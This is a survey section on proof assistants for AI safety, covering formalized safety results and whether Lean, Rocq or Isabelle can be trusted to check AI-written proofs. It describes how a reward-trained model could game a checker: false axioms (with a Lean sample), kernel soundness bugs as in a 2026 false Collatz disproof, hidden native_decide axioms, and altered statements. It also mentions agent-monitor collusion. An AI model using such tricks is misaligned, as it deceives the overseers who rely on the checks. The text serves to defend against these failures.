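A team can run software from any of these projects without learning the proof assistant behind it. For example, it can run its agents on seL4 without using Isabelle, as long as it sets up the system the way the theorems require. The choice of proof assistant matters once the team wants to change the verified code or build a new theorem on top of an existing one. A guard verified in Lean can run on seL4, but someone has to check by hand that the Lean model of the operating system agrees with the Isabelle theorem about the kernel.

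None of these projects verifies all the software that runs a large model on accelerators, including the drivers and the inference code. A more realistic goal is to leave that software unverified, confine it to one compartment and verify the small guard that its requests have to pass through. For a new guard, Lean with Aeneas is probably easiest to start with, because the engineer doesn't have to deal with pointers or separation logic. If the guard has to serve many agents at once, Rocq is the safer choice until Iris-Lean matures.

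## What have AI safety researchers formalized so far, and in which system?

AI safety researchers have formalized a few theorems about agents, debate and cooperation. They and others have also formalized some learning theory and parts of some security-critical software. Most of the early work was in HOL4, Rocq and Isabelle, but nearly all the safety theory formalized since 2023 is in Lean. The researchers mostly used the proof assistant they already knew, and few people outside the original teams have built on the results.

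### Reflection and Cartesian frames in HOL4

Suppose the spending guard can replace itself with a new version if someone supplies a proof that the new version also keeps to the limit. Verifying this requires knowing that whatever the guard's proof checker accepts is true. Logicians call this a reflection principle: if φ is provable, then φ. If each new version can install another, the principle has to apply at every replacement, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle. When φ is a plain falsehood, the principle amounts to the claim that the logic is consistent, which no consistent logic of this strength can prove about itself.

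In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this by assuming more. They worked in HOL4, a relative of Isabelle/HOL, and started from a copy of higher-order logic that Kumar and others had already built in it. An earlier theorem established that everything provable in the copy is true in every model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement and constructs a model in which the copied statement means the same as the original. So if the copied statement has a proof, the original is true. The program has about 1,800 lines, plus 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

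The model requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity too large to reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or unions. HOL4 can't prove that one exists, so it has to be an assumption, and each use of reflection needs one more such cardinal than the proof it reflects on. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore keep two counts. `Safe t v` means that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. `LCA t` means, roughly, that there are *t* of these cardinals, each larger than the last. Their reflection principle is:

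If "∀t. LCA t ⟹ Safe t v" is provable, then ∀t. LCA (t + 1) ⟹ Safe t v.

Each replacement uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to account for, so the original guard is safe for any number of updates, provided there are enough cardinals. That assumption is strong, but set theorists often work with stronger ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, wanted to find the engineering difficulties. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important one came from polymorphism, which lets a single definition, such as the length of a list, work for every type. Kumar's earlier work was in HOL4, and redoing it in another system would have been a large project. Fallenstein and Kumar don't argue that HOL4 is better than other systems. MIRI said its next step would be toy models of self-trusting agents.

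Kumar later used HOL4 to formalize Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's way of describing an agent's choices. *Cartesian Frames* introduces them as a way to add a first-person perspective to a set of possible worlds. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. Suppose an agent can buy or wait, and the guard approves or refuses. The agent can prevent a purchase by waiting, but it can't guarantee one, because the guard may refuse. The definitions need little beyond sets and functions, so HOL4's smaller library matters less here than it would for a theorem about probability.

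### Debate in Lean

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published a Lean formalization of the main protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024). In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, in the hope that the honest one can expose the other's mistakes. The original theory let the honest debater do an exponential amount of work. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount, even against an opponent who does exponentially more.

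Alice and Bob debate the result of a long computation that makes random choices and consults an oracle, which could stand for human judgement. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. If Bob accepts her figure, the protocol flips a coin with that probability and moves on. If Bob objects, the judge, Vera, checks only that step and the debate ends, however long the computation is.

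The theorem requires the computation to be Lipschitz, meaning a small change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probability of the final answer by at most a proportionally small amount. Without this condition, Alice could misstate each probability by too little for Bob to object and still make the final answer wrong.

According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version doesn't cover memory use and counts only oracle queries as time. Its Lipschitz condition is slightly weaker than the paper's, so its theorem is slightly stronger. Like the paper, it shows that an honest strategy wins, but not that training would produce a debater that uses this strategy.

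In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the project a fun exercise that helped him learn how Lean 4 differs from Lean 3. He also wanted the basic definitions in place for follow-up results. The project uses Mathlib, but Irving wrote his own probability type, `Prob`, for distributions with finitely many outcomes. Mathlib's closest equivalent, `PMF`, also allows infinitely many outcomes, so a user has to prove that an expectation exists before calculating with it. Irving wasn't certain that writing his own type was the right decision, but he took his annoyance at those extra proofs as some evidence for it. He suggested adding a type like `Prob` to Mathlib.

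### Agents that read each other's code

In open-source game theory, programs play games after reading each other's source code. This is relevant to AI safety because an agent and its monitor might collude, especially if they know a lot about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The program DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some length *k*, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise, it defects.

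Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each needs a proof about what the other does. Let C be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. The proof system can show from the program's text that if C has a short enough proof, then C is true. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C, and a version of it for proofs of limited length completes the argument. Löb's theorem also limits Fallenstein and Kumar's guard, because it implies that a logic can prove the reflection principle only for statements that it can prove anyway.

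*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this theory in Lean, using the logic library Foundation. It also settles an open problem about DupocBot's match against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The proof relies on transposition, which works roughly as follows when the two programs have the same search limit. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the two programs and the two actions throughout turns it into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. CupodBot would find that proof and defect, contradicting the first proof. So neither program finds a proof, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates. The argument depends on exact proof lengths, so Duclaux and colleagues had to specify a concrete proof system.

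An earlier version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs, which gives 45 pairings if each program also plays itself. People proved the outcomes by hand, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. Duclaux and colleagues say they chose Lean because it can check generated proofs independently, which provides feedback for AI provers, though Rocq can do this too.

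### Natural latents, and other recent Lean work

Natural latents are part of an attempt to find out whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts. Let X and Y be two reviews of the same film. The identity of the film explains why the reviews resemble each other, and a reader could work it out from either one, so it is a natural latent for the pair. For a latent Λ that may involve randomness, the total error is

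I(X;Y | Λ) + I(Λ;X | Y) + I(Λ;Y | X).

Here I(X;Y | Λ) is the information X and Y still share once Λ is known. The other two terms measure how much each observation adds about Λ once the other is known. The conjecture was that, for some fixed number C, whenever Λ has a small error, there is a deterministic latent Γ, computed from X and Y without randomness, whose error is at most C times as large.

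David Lorell and John Wentworth once thought they had proved a similar result with C = 9, but other researchers found a flaw. Lorell then spent about a month having language models write proofs in Lean. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, he reports a proof with C = 1771. He published the Lean code, and other forum users reduced the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. Someone showed that the constant must be above 2, using exact computation but not Lean.

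This is the clearest example so far of outsiders reusing a safety formalization. They could improve an AI's proof without reading all of it, because Lean checked the parts they relied on. One commenter had formalized the conjecture by hand before Lorell's post appeared. With a little connecting code, Lorell's proof also proved that version, which was good evidence that the AI had proved the intended theorem. Another contributor checked and approved the statement of a generalization to any number of observations, then noticed that it covered only a weaker kind of natural latent than he meant. He has since proved the stronger version.

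Other recent Lean projects are less closely related to safety or less complete. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The paper presents this as a rigorous foundation for alignment, but an agent with harmful preferences can also satisfy the axioms. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves some of its results in Lean, without added axioms, and lists what remains to be formalized. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* formalizes a wrapper that binds AI agents to their promises to cooperate, so that they don't have to read each other's code.

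For *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an AI agent developed the theory in ordinary language. The researchers then had the results formalized in Lean and cleaned up the code so that others working on interpretability could use it.

### Value iteration in Rocq and Isabelle

Value iteration allows a fairer comparison, because researchers have formalized it in both Rocq and Isabelle. It is a basic method for finding the best policy in a Markov decision process. The method keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward the agent can expect from each state s, and repeatedly improves it:

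V_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

The sum runs over possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let B be the operation that turns V into V_new. The method works because B is a contraction. For any two estimates V and W:

max over s of |B(V)(s) − B(W)(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|

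For any fixed action, the rewards are the same in both calculations, so they cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences V(s′) − W(s′). That average can't be larger than the largest difference. Taking the best action can't widen the gap either, because the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries.

Repeatedly applying a contraction leads to the same fixed point from any start, if the space has no gaps (Banach's fixed-point theorem). Here the fixed point is the true optimal value. For example, if an agent earns one point per step forever and γ is 0.95, that value is 20. Starting from 0, the first three estimates are 1, 1.95 and 2.85, and each error is 95% of the one before.

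Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, proved this in Rocq in *CertRL* (2020). They took real analysis from the Coquelicot library and Banach's theorem from earlier work by Boldo and others on a different problem. A reusable rule based on that theorem kept their proofs short, and one of the main proofs takes about as many lines in Rocq as in English. They wrote their own probability type, a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to 1, which is nearly the same as the `Prob` type Irving wrote three years later in another system. They also used dependent types to give each state its own set of available actions.

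Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) is an Isabelle formalization of about 13,000 lines. They say the project was viable largely because of Isabelle's existing libraries, which covered measure theory, probability over infinite sequences, operators on bounded functions and a verified method for solving linear equations. The Archive of Formal Proofs already had a definition of Markov decision processes, but it didn't let an agent choose actions at random, so they wrote a more flexible one.

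| | CertRL, in Rocq | Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Own type for finite distributions | Isabelle's general probability library |
| Meaning of "value" | Sum of the expected rewards at each step | Expected total reward over whole histories |
| Policies compared (infinite horizon) | Fixed rules without randomness | All, including random ones that use the past |
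| Program to run | No | Yes, in Standard ML |

Vajjha and colleagues consider the definition based on whole histories hard to work with and unnecessary. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz consider it more natural, and they proved that it agrees with the simpler one. For a safety theorem, having definitions that readers can check for themselves matters more than convenience. Their Isabelle version lets readers check the familiar textbook definition while the proofs use the simpler one.

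Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also found gaps in the standard textbook's treatment of a faster variant of value iteration. They proved that a best decision rule always exists, which the textbook's author had assumed without proof. They also had to change the variant's last step to guarantee that the resulting policy is close to optimal.

The verified program uses exact fractions, which grow longer with each iteration and slow it down. Floating-point arithmetic is much faster but loses the guarantee. An unverified Rust program therefore does nearly all the iterations in floating point and passes its answer to the verified program, which performs the last one exactly. This is safe because the theorem holds for any starting estimate, including a wrong one. CompCert's register allocation uses the same idea.

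Isabelle's automation helped, but it worked poorly on infinite sums and integrals. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to show that each sum existed before doing the algebra, much as Irving would have had to with `PMF`.

Both projects assume that the agent knows all the probabilities and that a table can hold all the states. Neither covers a neural network that learns by trial and error. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends the Isabelle work to larger problems, in which several variables together describe each state.

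### Generalization bounds and neural networks

A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest kind applies to a finite set H of possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *m* training examples, every model in H satisfies:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Bagnall and Stewart proved bounds of this type in Rocq in 2019. The bounds apply to neural networks whose weights have a fixed number of bits, because there are only finitely many such networks. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz point out that the automatic solvers used to test a network's robustness can't prove a statement of this kind.

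The bound is of little use for large models, though. A network with 1,000 16-bit weights and 60,000 training examples gets a margin of about 30 percentage points. With a million weights, the margin is over 900 points, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

Better bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and they also work for infinite classes. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Lean formalization of such a bound, along with Lean work on reinforcement learning theory. Together with the statistical learning libraries described earlier, this work puts Lean ahead of Rocq in learning theory. These theorems still assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. A model that behaves well in testing and badly once deployed violates that assumption.

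TorchLean (2026) formalizes individual neural networks in Lean. A user defines a network in a style similar to PyTorch, then uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it. This avoids the common problem of the verified network differing slightly from the one that runs. TorchLean also explicitly models 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, including rounding.

One of its methods passes intervals through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 3y, where x is between 0 and 1 and y is between 0.5 and 1. The result is between −3 and 0.5. If the next step replaces negative numbers with 0, the output is between 0 and 0.5. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the final output for a range of inputs. The limits get looser with each layer, and it's hard to define "honest" for a language model in terms of inputs and outputs, so the method suits small controllers better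 than chatbots.

### Inference on seL4 and a cryptographic library

muInference is a minimal set of programs for running an AI model inside seL4, the verified microkernel. It runs on an ordinary processor, which is slow but avoids seL4's problem with AI accelerators. The seL4 proofs cover the kernel that isolates the model, not the code that runs it.

The Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit, is writing specifications for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. The library does arithmetic modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too big for one machine integer, so it stores each as five smaller ones:

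value(a) = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

A specification for addition requires value(result) and value(a) + value(b) to leave the same remainder when divided by p, provided the five parts are small enough not to overflow. It has to use remainders because the same number can have several representations.

The foundation writes such specifications in both Lean and Verus. In Verus, they sit next to the Rust code, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. This is convenient, but no small kernel checks the result, so the user has to trust Verus and the solver. For Lean, Aeneas first translates the Rust code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so the user has to trust the translation instead. Having both is useful because a disagreement between the two specifications would point to a mistake in one of them. The library has also become a test of how well AI models write proofs.

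### Why they chose these systems, and who has reused the work

| Project | System | What it built on |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | HOL4 | Kumar's earlier formalization of higher-order logic |
| CertRL | Rocq | Coquelicot and Boldo's fixed-point theorem |
| Markov decision processes | Isabelle | Isabelle's analysis and probability libraries |
| Debate | Lean | Mathlib, with its own probability type |
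| Open-source game theory | Lean | Foundation |
| muInference | seL4, verified in Isabelle | seL4's existing proofs |
| curve25519-dalek | Lean and Verus | Aeneas, for the Lean version |

For the older projects, the researchers' existing skills explain the choice of system better than technical merit does. Kumar had already worked in HOL4, and Irving in Lean 3. CertRL reuses code from Q\*cert, an earlier Rocq project that Shinnar had worked on. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz were at TU Munich, where Nipkow's group develops Isabelle. None of these papers compares several systems to pick the best. Isabelle's probability library did help the work on decision processes considerably, but Schäffeler and Abdulaziz would probably have used Isabelle anyway.

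Researchers' prior skills explain less of their choice of system since 2025. Language models wrote Lorell's proof, and Lean was the natural choice because so much work on AI-written proofs uses it. seL4 was the obvious kernel for muInference because few others have comparable proofs.

Researchers have rarely reused earlier formalizations. None of the later projects described here builds on the reflection work, the debate formalization or CertRL. Reservoir lists only one version of the debate project, which still depends on a Mathlib release from mid-2024. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, cites the Lean work on open-source games, but a citation doesn't show that anyone has built on the code.

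Even within one system, researchers often redo earlier work. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) also covers value iteration, but it represents the probabilities as matrices, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz built their own version instead of extending it. Researchers do reuse general mathematics, such as measure theory and fixed-point theorems. For a team starting now, a system's general libraries therefore matter more than the safety results already in it.

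Natural latents are the exception. Reuse may have been more likely there because the code was public and recent, several people cared about the same number, and AI models did most of the tedious work of understanding someone else's proof. Lorell says that Resolution, a new alignment organization, works in roughly the same way. Irving, one of its founders, has announced a $160 million grant for it, which is probably far more than any project in this section cost.

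## Which system can be trusted to check proofs written by AI?

Lean currently gives the most practical protection against a deceptive AI-written proof, although it also had the most public failure of 2026, when its kernel accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture in July. Lean's developers have since added several other checkers, two of which come with machine-checked proofs about their own behaviour. Isabelle's kernel enforces a simpler logic and has fewer known bugs than Lean's, but there are fewer ways to recheck its proofs outside Isabelle. Rocq falls somewhere between the two. In all three systems, a correct proof of the wrong statement is more likely than a kernel bug.

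### Why AI is a harder author to check

A mathematician who uses a proof checker usually wants the theorem to be true, and will probably report any bug they find in the checker. An AI system trained with a reward for each accepted proof gets the same reward for a fake proof that the checker accepts as for a real one, so training reinforces both. Such a system can also make millions of attempts, so it may hit a bug that no human author would come across. A capable model can also look for bugs on purpose by reading the checker's source code.

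AI-written proofs can be so long that anyone is unlikely to notice something odd in them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI wrote its 13-million-line Fermat proof in 11 days.

So far, the worry that AI systems will attack a kernel on their own initiative is theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. He works on Lean's checkers at the Lean FRO, so he would probably have heard of a real case. But people using AI found several kernel bugs in the summer of 2026, so the ability clearly exists. A safety team that trains models on accepted proofs shouldn't assume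 the models will never use it.

### Kernel bugs, hidden axioms and wrong statements

Suppose a team rewards a model for proving `never_over`, the theorem that the guard keeps spending within its limit. The model could exploit a soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. It could then prove any statement, including both `never_over` and its opposite, because everything follows from a contradiction.

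The model could also assume what it was supposed to prove:

```
axiom budget_ok (limit spent : Nat) (costs : List Nat) :
    run limit spent costs ≤ limit

theorem never_over (limit spent : Nat) (costs : List Nat)
    (h : spent ≤ limit) : run limit spent costs ≤ limit :=
  budget_ok limit spent costs
```

Lean correctly accepts this file, since the theorem follows from the axiom. But the axiom is false because it omits the condition that the agent starts within its limit. An agent that starts over the limit and buys nothing is still over it. The command `#print axioms never_over` would list `budget_ok`.

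Some axioms are harder to spot in the source. Lean's `native_decide` tactic answers a question by running compiled code and adds an axiom that the answer is right. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find an extreme case in which Lean's compiled code for cutting up strings disagreed with the logical definition of the same operation. That disagreement yields a contradiction, and therefore a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean's editor marked with its usual blue check marks. The kernel had no bug, and the added axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days of the report.

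Placeholders can slip through too. Isabelle's batch build is supposed to reject any theory that contains `sorry`, but the version released in December 2025 accepted such theories because a change in the default options made the build treat its input as interactive work. The bug did not affect Isabelle's inference rules, but an automatic reward for successful builds would still have rewarded unfinished proofs. A new release replaced that version in January (Makarius, 2026, *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*).

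Third, the model could change the statement. It could redefine `step` so that the guard refuses every purchase. The theorem would then be easy to prove and the guard useless, but any kernel would still accept the proof.

Lean's Comparator tool checks for hidden axioms and altered statements. The team writes the definitions and the theorem in one file, without a proof, and the model supplies its solution in another. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and checks that it proves the same theorem about the same definitions, using only axioms the team has allowed. It then has the kernel check the exported proof in a fresh process. Lean's manual recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. A model can still get a bad result through Comparator if the kernel has a bug or if the team's own file misstates the theorem or a definition.

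### The false disproof of Collatz

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), an attacker needed to run code in the same process as the kernel. A Lean file can do this through metaprogramming, which lets authors write programs that run while Lean processes the file. Such programs could already be used to cheat in more direct ways. Comparator checks the proof in a separate process, so the bug didn't affect it.

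The next bug did affect it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, whose HOL4 work appeared in the previous section, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample, and Kumar's file didn't contain one. But the file had no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda, accepted it.

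Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team had a fix within an hour and released a patched version the same day, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The mistake was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types whose values contain collections of values of the same type, such as a tree in which every node has a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these types into simpler ones before it checks them. If a type had a parameter that its data never used, the translation dropped whatever the author had supplied for it, without the kernel ever checking it. An attacker could hide a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction from it. An ordinary Lean user would never have run into this, because the part of Lean that reads source files catches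 such expressions first. The attacker had to use metaprogramming to pass the declaration straight to the kernel.

nanoda is a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and it did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated bug of its own, a missing check on a name in expressions that extract one field from a structure. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place where Lean's kernel didn't look. Each checker therefore missed the problem for a different reason.

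Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before the Lean report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, the public report gave it one of the two bugs it needed to get past both checkers. A team that relies on several checkers should install fixes quickly, since a model with internet access can read bug reports as soon as anyone else can.

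A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, wouldn't have helped, because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's and had the same bug. lean4lean is meant to come with a proof that it follows Lean's rules, but in July the proof didn't yet cover that part of the code. De Moura says finishing the proof would have exposed the mistake.

### The bug hunt and the October release

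Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. The notes for version 4.33.0 of 10 August (Lean, 2026) classify three of them as soundness fixes and one as a possible soundness issue. The other two changed the kernel's behaviour but didn't fix any known way to prove a false theorem. One of the three soundness bugs could allow a false proof to pass Comparator if Comparator used only the official kernel.

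On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem about the wider hunt for soundness bugs. Breitner remembers a short spike in bug discoveries that summer across Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. He thinks the new AI models had simply become very good at finding bugs.

On 15 October, de Moura announced that Lean 4.35.0 had a new command, `lake check`. It exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, using the official kernel without the software that usually surrounds it. The stricter `lake check --paranoid` also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

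| Kernel | Written in | Why it adds protection |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | A different author wrote it from scratch |
| lean4lean | Lean | A proof of its correctness is under way |
| con-leche | Lean | It has a complete consistency proof |
| con-ron | Rust | It has a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm |

If a team trains a model on accepted proofs, the model now has to find a single proof that exploits a different flaw in each of several programs, which is considerably less likely than finding one that exploits a flaw in a single program. But the external kernels can't yet handle the largest projects, and de Moura reports that Lean users are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

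### What con-leche's proof establishes

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type stands for a set and each term for a member of its type's set. The false proposition stands for the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it, because that proof would have to stand for a member of a set that has none. No mistake in con-leche's algorithm can therefore let a contradiction through.

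Breitner had first tried a less ambitious approach. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz bug report, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a small built-in logic for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. This would have shown that each proof it accepted was correct, but not that the checker was correct in general. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, but proving every step made it too slow. con-leche doesn't have to do this because one proof covers every run. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

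The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and this looks circular after the summer's kernel bugs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) name this kind of regress as one of three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. The limit is real but fairly mild here, because the known kernel bugs required specially malformed declarations. A sceptic can also check the consistency proof with nanoda or read its main ideas, which Breitner's project has written up.

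The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also limited the self-replacing guard in the previous section, makes some assumption like this unavoidable. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which include the spending-limit theorem. Someone who distrusts Lean's logic on such a statement would have to distrust that set theory as well, and few mathematicians do.

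A more practical weakness is that con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime (the supporting code that manages memory, files and large numbers), which have no such proof. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* reported that a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could overflow a memory buffer in Lean's runtime. The report concerned a compression library that AI had verified in Lean, but the library's proofs did not cover the runtime.

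Breitner made con-ron for this reason. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, the tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so a false proof that exploits a bug in one should fail in the other.

When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, soon after con-leche appeared, people used the new checker to find out whether the proof was valid.

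### Paulson's objection to proof terms

Five days after Kumar published the Collatz file, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the file showed what was wrong with Lean's whole design. Lean stores a complete proof term so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got through a proof assistant's kernel.

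De Moura's report two days later is the best evidence against this. It shows that nanoda caught every bug that the OpenAI search found in Lean's kernel. One of those bugs got past Comparator when it used only the official kernel, so in at least that case a second checker would have stopped a false proof that the first let through. The only exception to nanoda's record is the case Paulson wrote about. Paulson can still say that an AI system discovered these bugs, not nanoda, and there is still no known case in which a second checker caught a false theorem that somebody had submitted in earnest. But a checker that rejects a forged proof does its job whoever forged it.

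Paulson's other argument, that systems with proof terms put too much into the kernel, has held up better. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was, and Paulson attributes several of Rocq's past soundness bugs to built-in rules for recursive functions and pattern matching. Isabelle/HOL's logic has no built-in rules for any of these. When an Isabelle user defines a tree or a recursive function, code outside the kernel constructs it from more basic notions and proves that it behaves as expected, so a mistake in that code produces an error message rather than a contradiction.

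Paulson wasn't sure why dependent type theories don't do the same, and guessed that the reason was technical. Within three weeks Breitner had shown that much of it is possible. As a by-product of his abandoned checker, he released a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves the rules that the kernel would otherwise accept without proof. The tool isn't a drop-in replacement, because it proves these rules as theorems, whereas Lean's kernel applies them automatically when it compares two expressions. It still suggests that Lean's kernel is larger than it needs to be. The Lean FRO seems to agree, since Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the kernel's rules and writing smaller kernels.

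However, storing proofs doesn't require a larger kernel, since Isabelle can also record proof terms without enlarging its own. Paulson's argument is therefore a good reason to shrink Lean's kernel, but a weaker reason to discard proofs.

De Moura defends proof terms mainly as a protection against malicious authors. After the Collatz bug, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. He replied that this would not be enough, because a malicious author could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or alter its memory. The kernel must be able to check a proof in a separate process, without relying on anything the author's code has touched. A proof term makes this possible, whereas a theorem in the LCF approach exists only in the memory of the process that ran the author's tactics.

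De Moura therefore has the stronger case when proofs are written by a model that may run arbitrary code. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care about soundness above all, and mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice. Those systems have very small kernels, but a safety team using them would give up most of the libraries and tools described in previous sections.

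### Rocq and Isabelle under the same scrutiny

Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, with the affected versions and an estimate of how easily someone could exploit each one. In 2020 the MetaCoq (now MetaRocq) team wrote that people had found an average of about one critical bug a year. People found more than that in Lean in July 2026 alone. The comparison is somewhat biased in Rocq's favor, because nobody has reported using a specialized AI system to look for bugs in its kernel, as OpenAI did with Lean's.

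Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk`, rechecks the proofs in compiled files and can list the axioms they use. It protects against damaged or altered files and sessions in which something went wrong. It is less useful against kernel bugs because it shares most of its type-checking code with the kernel. In this respect it resembles lean4lean in July more than nanoda.

Checking the proof in a fresh process is still worthwhile. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on Rocq's forum, one contributor warns that a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, making the session's results worthless, and isn't sure how to prevent this. A team that lets a model write Rocq plugins or low-level code should therefore never accept the result from the session that ran that code.

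To address kernel bugs, MetaRocq's developers formalized Rocq's logic in Rocq, wrote a type checker for it and proved that the checker accepts exactly the terms the rules allow. The published checker leaves out the module system and a few other features, and it doesn't replace the kernel that ships with Rocq. Because of Gödel's theorem, the developers also had to assume that every computation in a well-typed term ends.

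con-leche's theorem says something different. MetaRocq's proof shows that the program follows Rocq's rules and takes it on trust that the rules are sound. The con-leche proof shows that whatever the program accepts is consistent, provided set theory is. For someone worried about a false theorem, con-leche's guarantee is more direct. MetaRocq's is more useful to someone who wants to know what Rocq's rules actually are, and its formalization of them also serves as a basis for verified compilation.

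Isabelle has a good record, but it has had soundness bugs. Paulson refers readers to an earlier post about them, *Broken proofs* (January 2026), and says that for all he knows a "monstrous" new one will turn up tomorrow. He thinks Isabelle has had more than HOL Light or HOL4 but far fewer than some other systems. In the best-known case, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that a user could derive a contradiction by defining a constant and a type in terms of each other. Isabelle's check for circular definitions missed this, and its developers then tightened the check. The bug qualifies Paulson's point about honest toil, because even when a system constructs everything from basic notions, its users have to trust the code that checks definitions.

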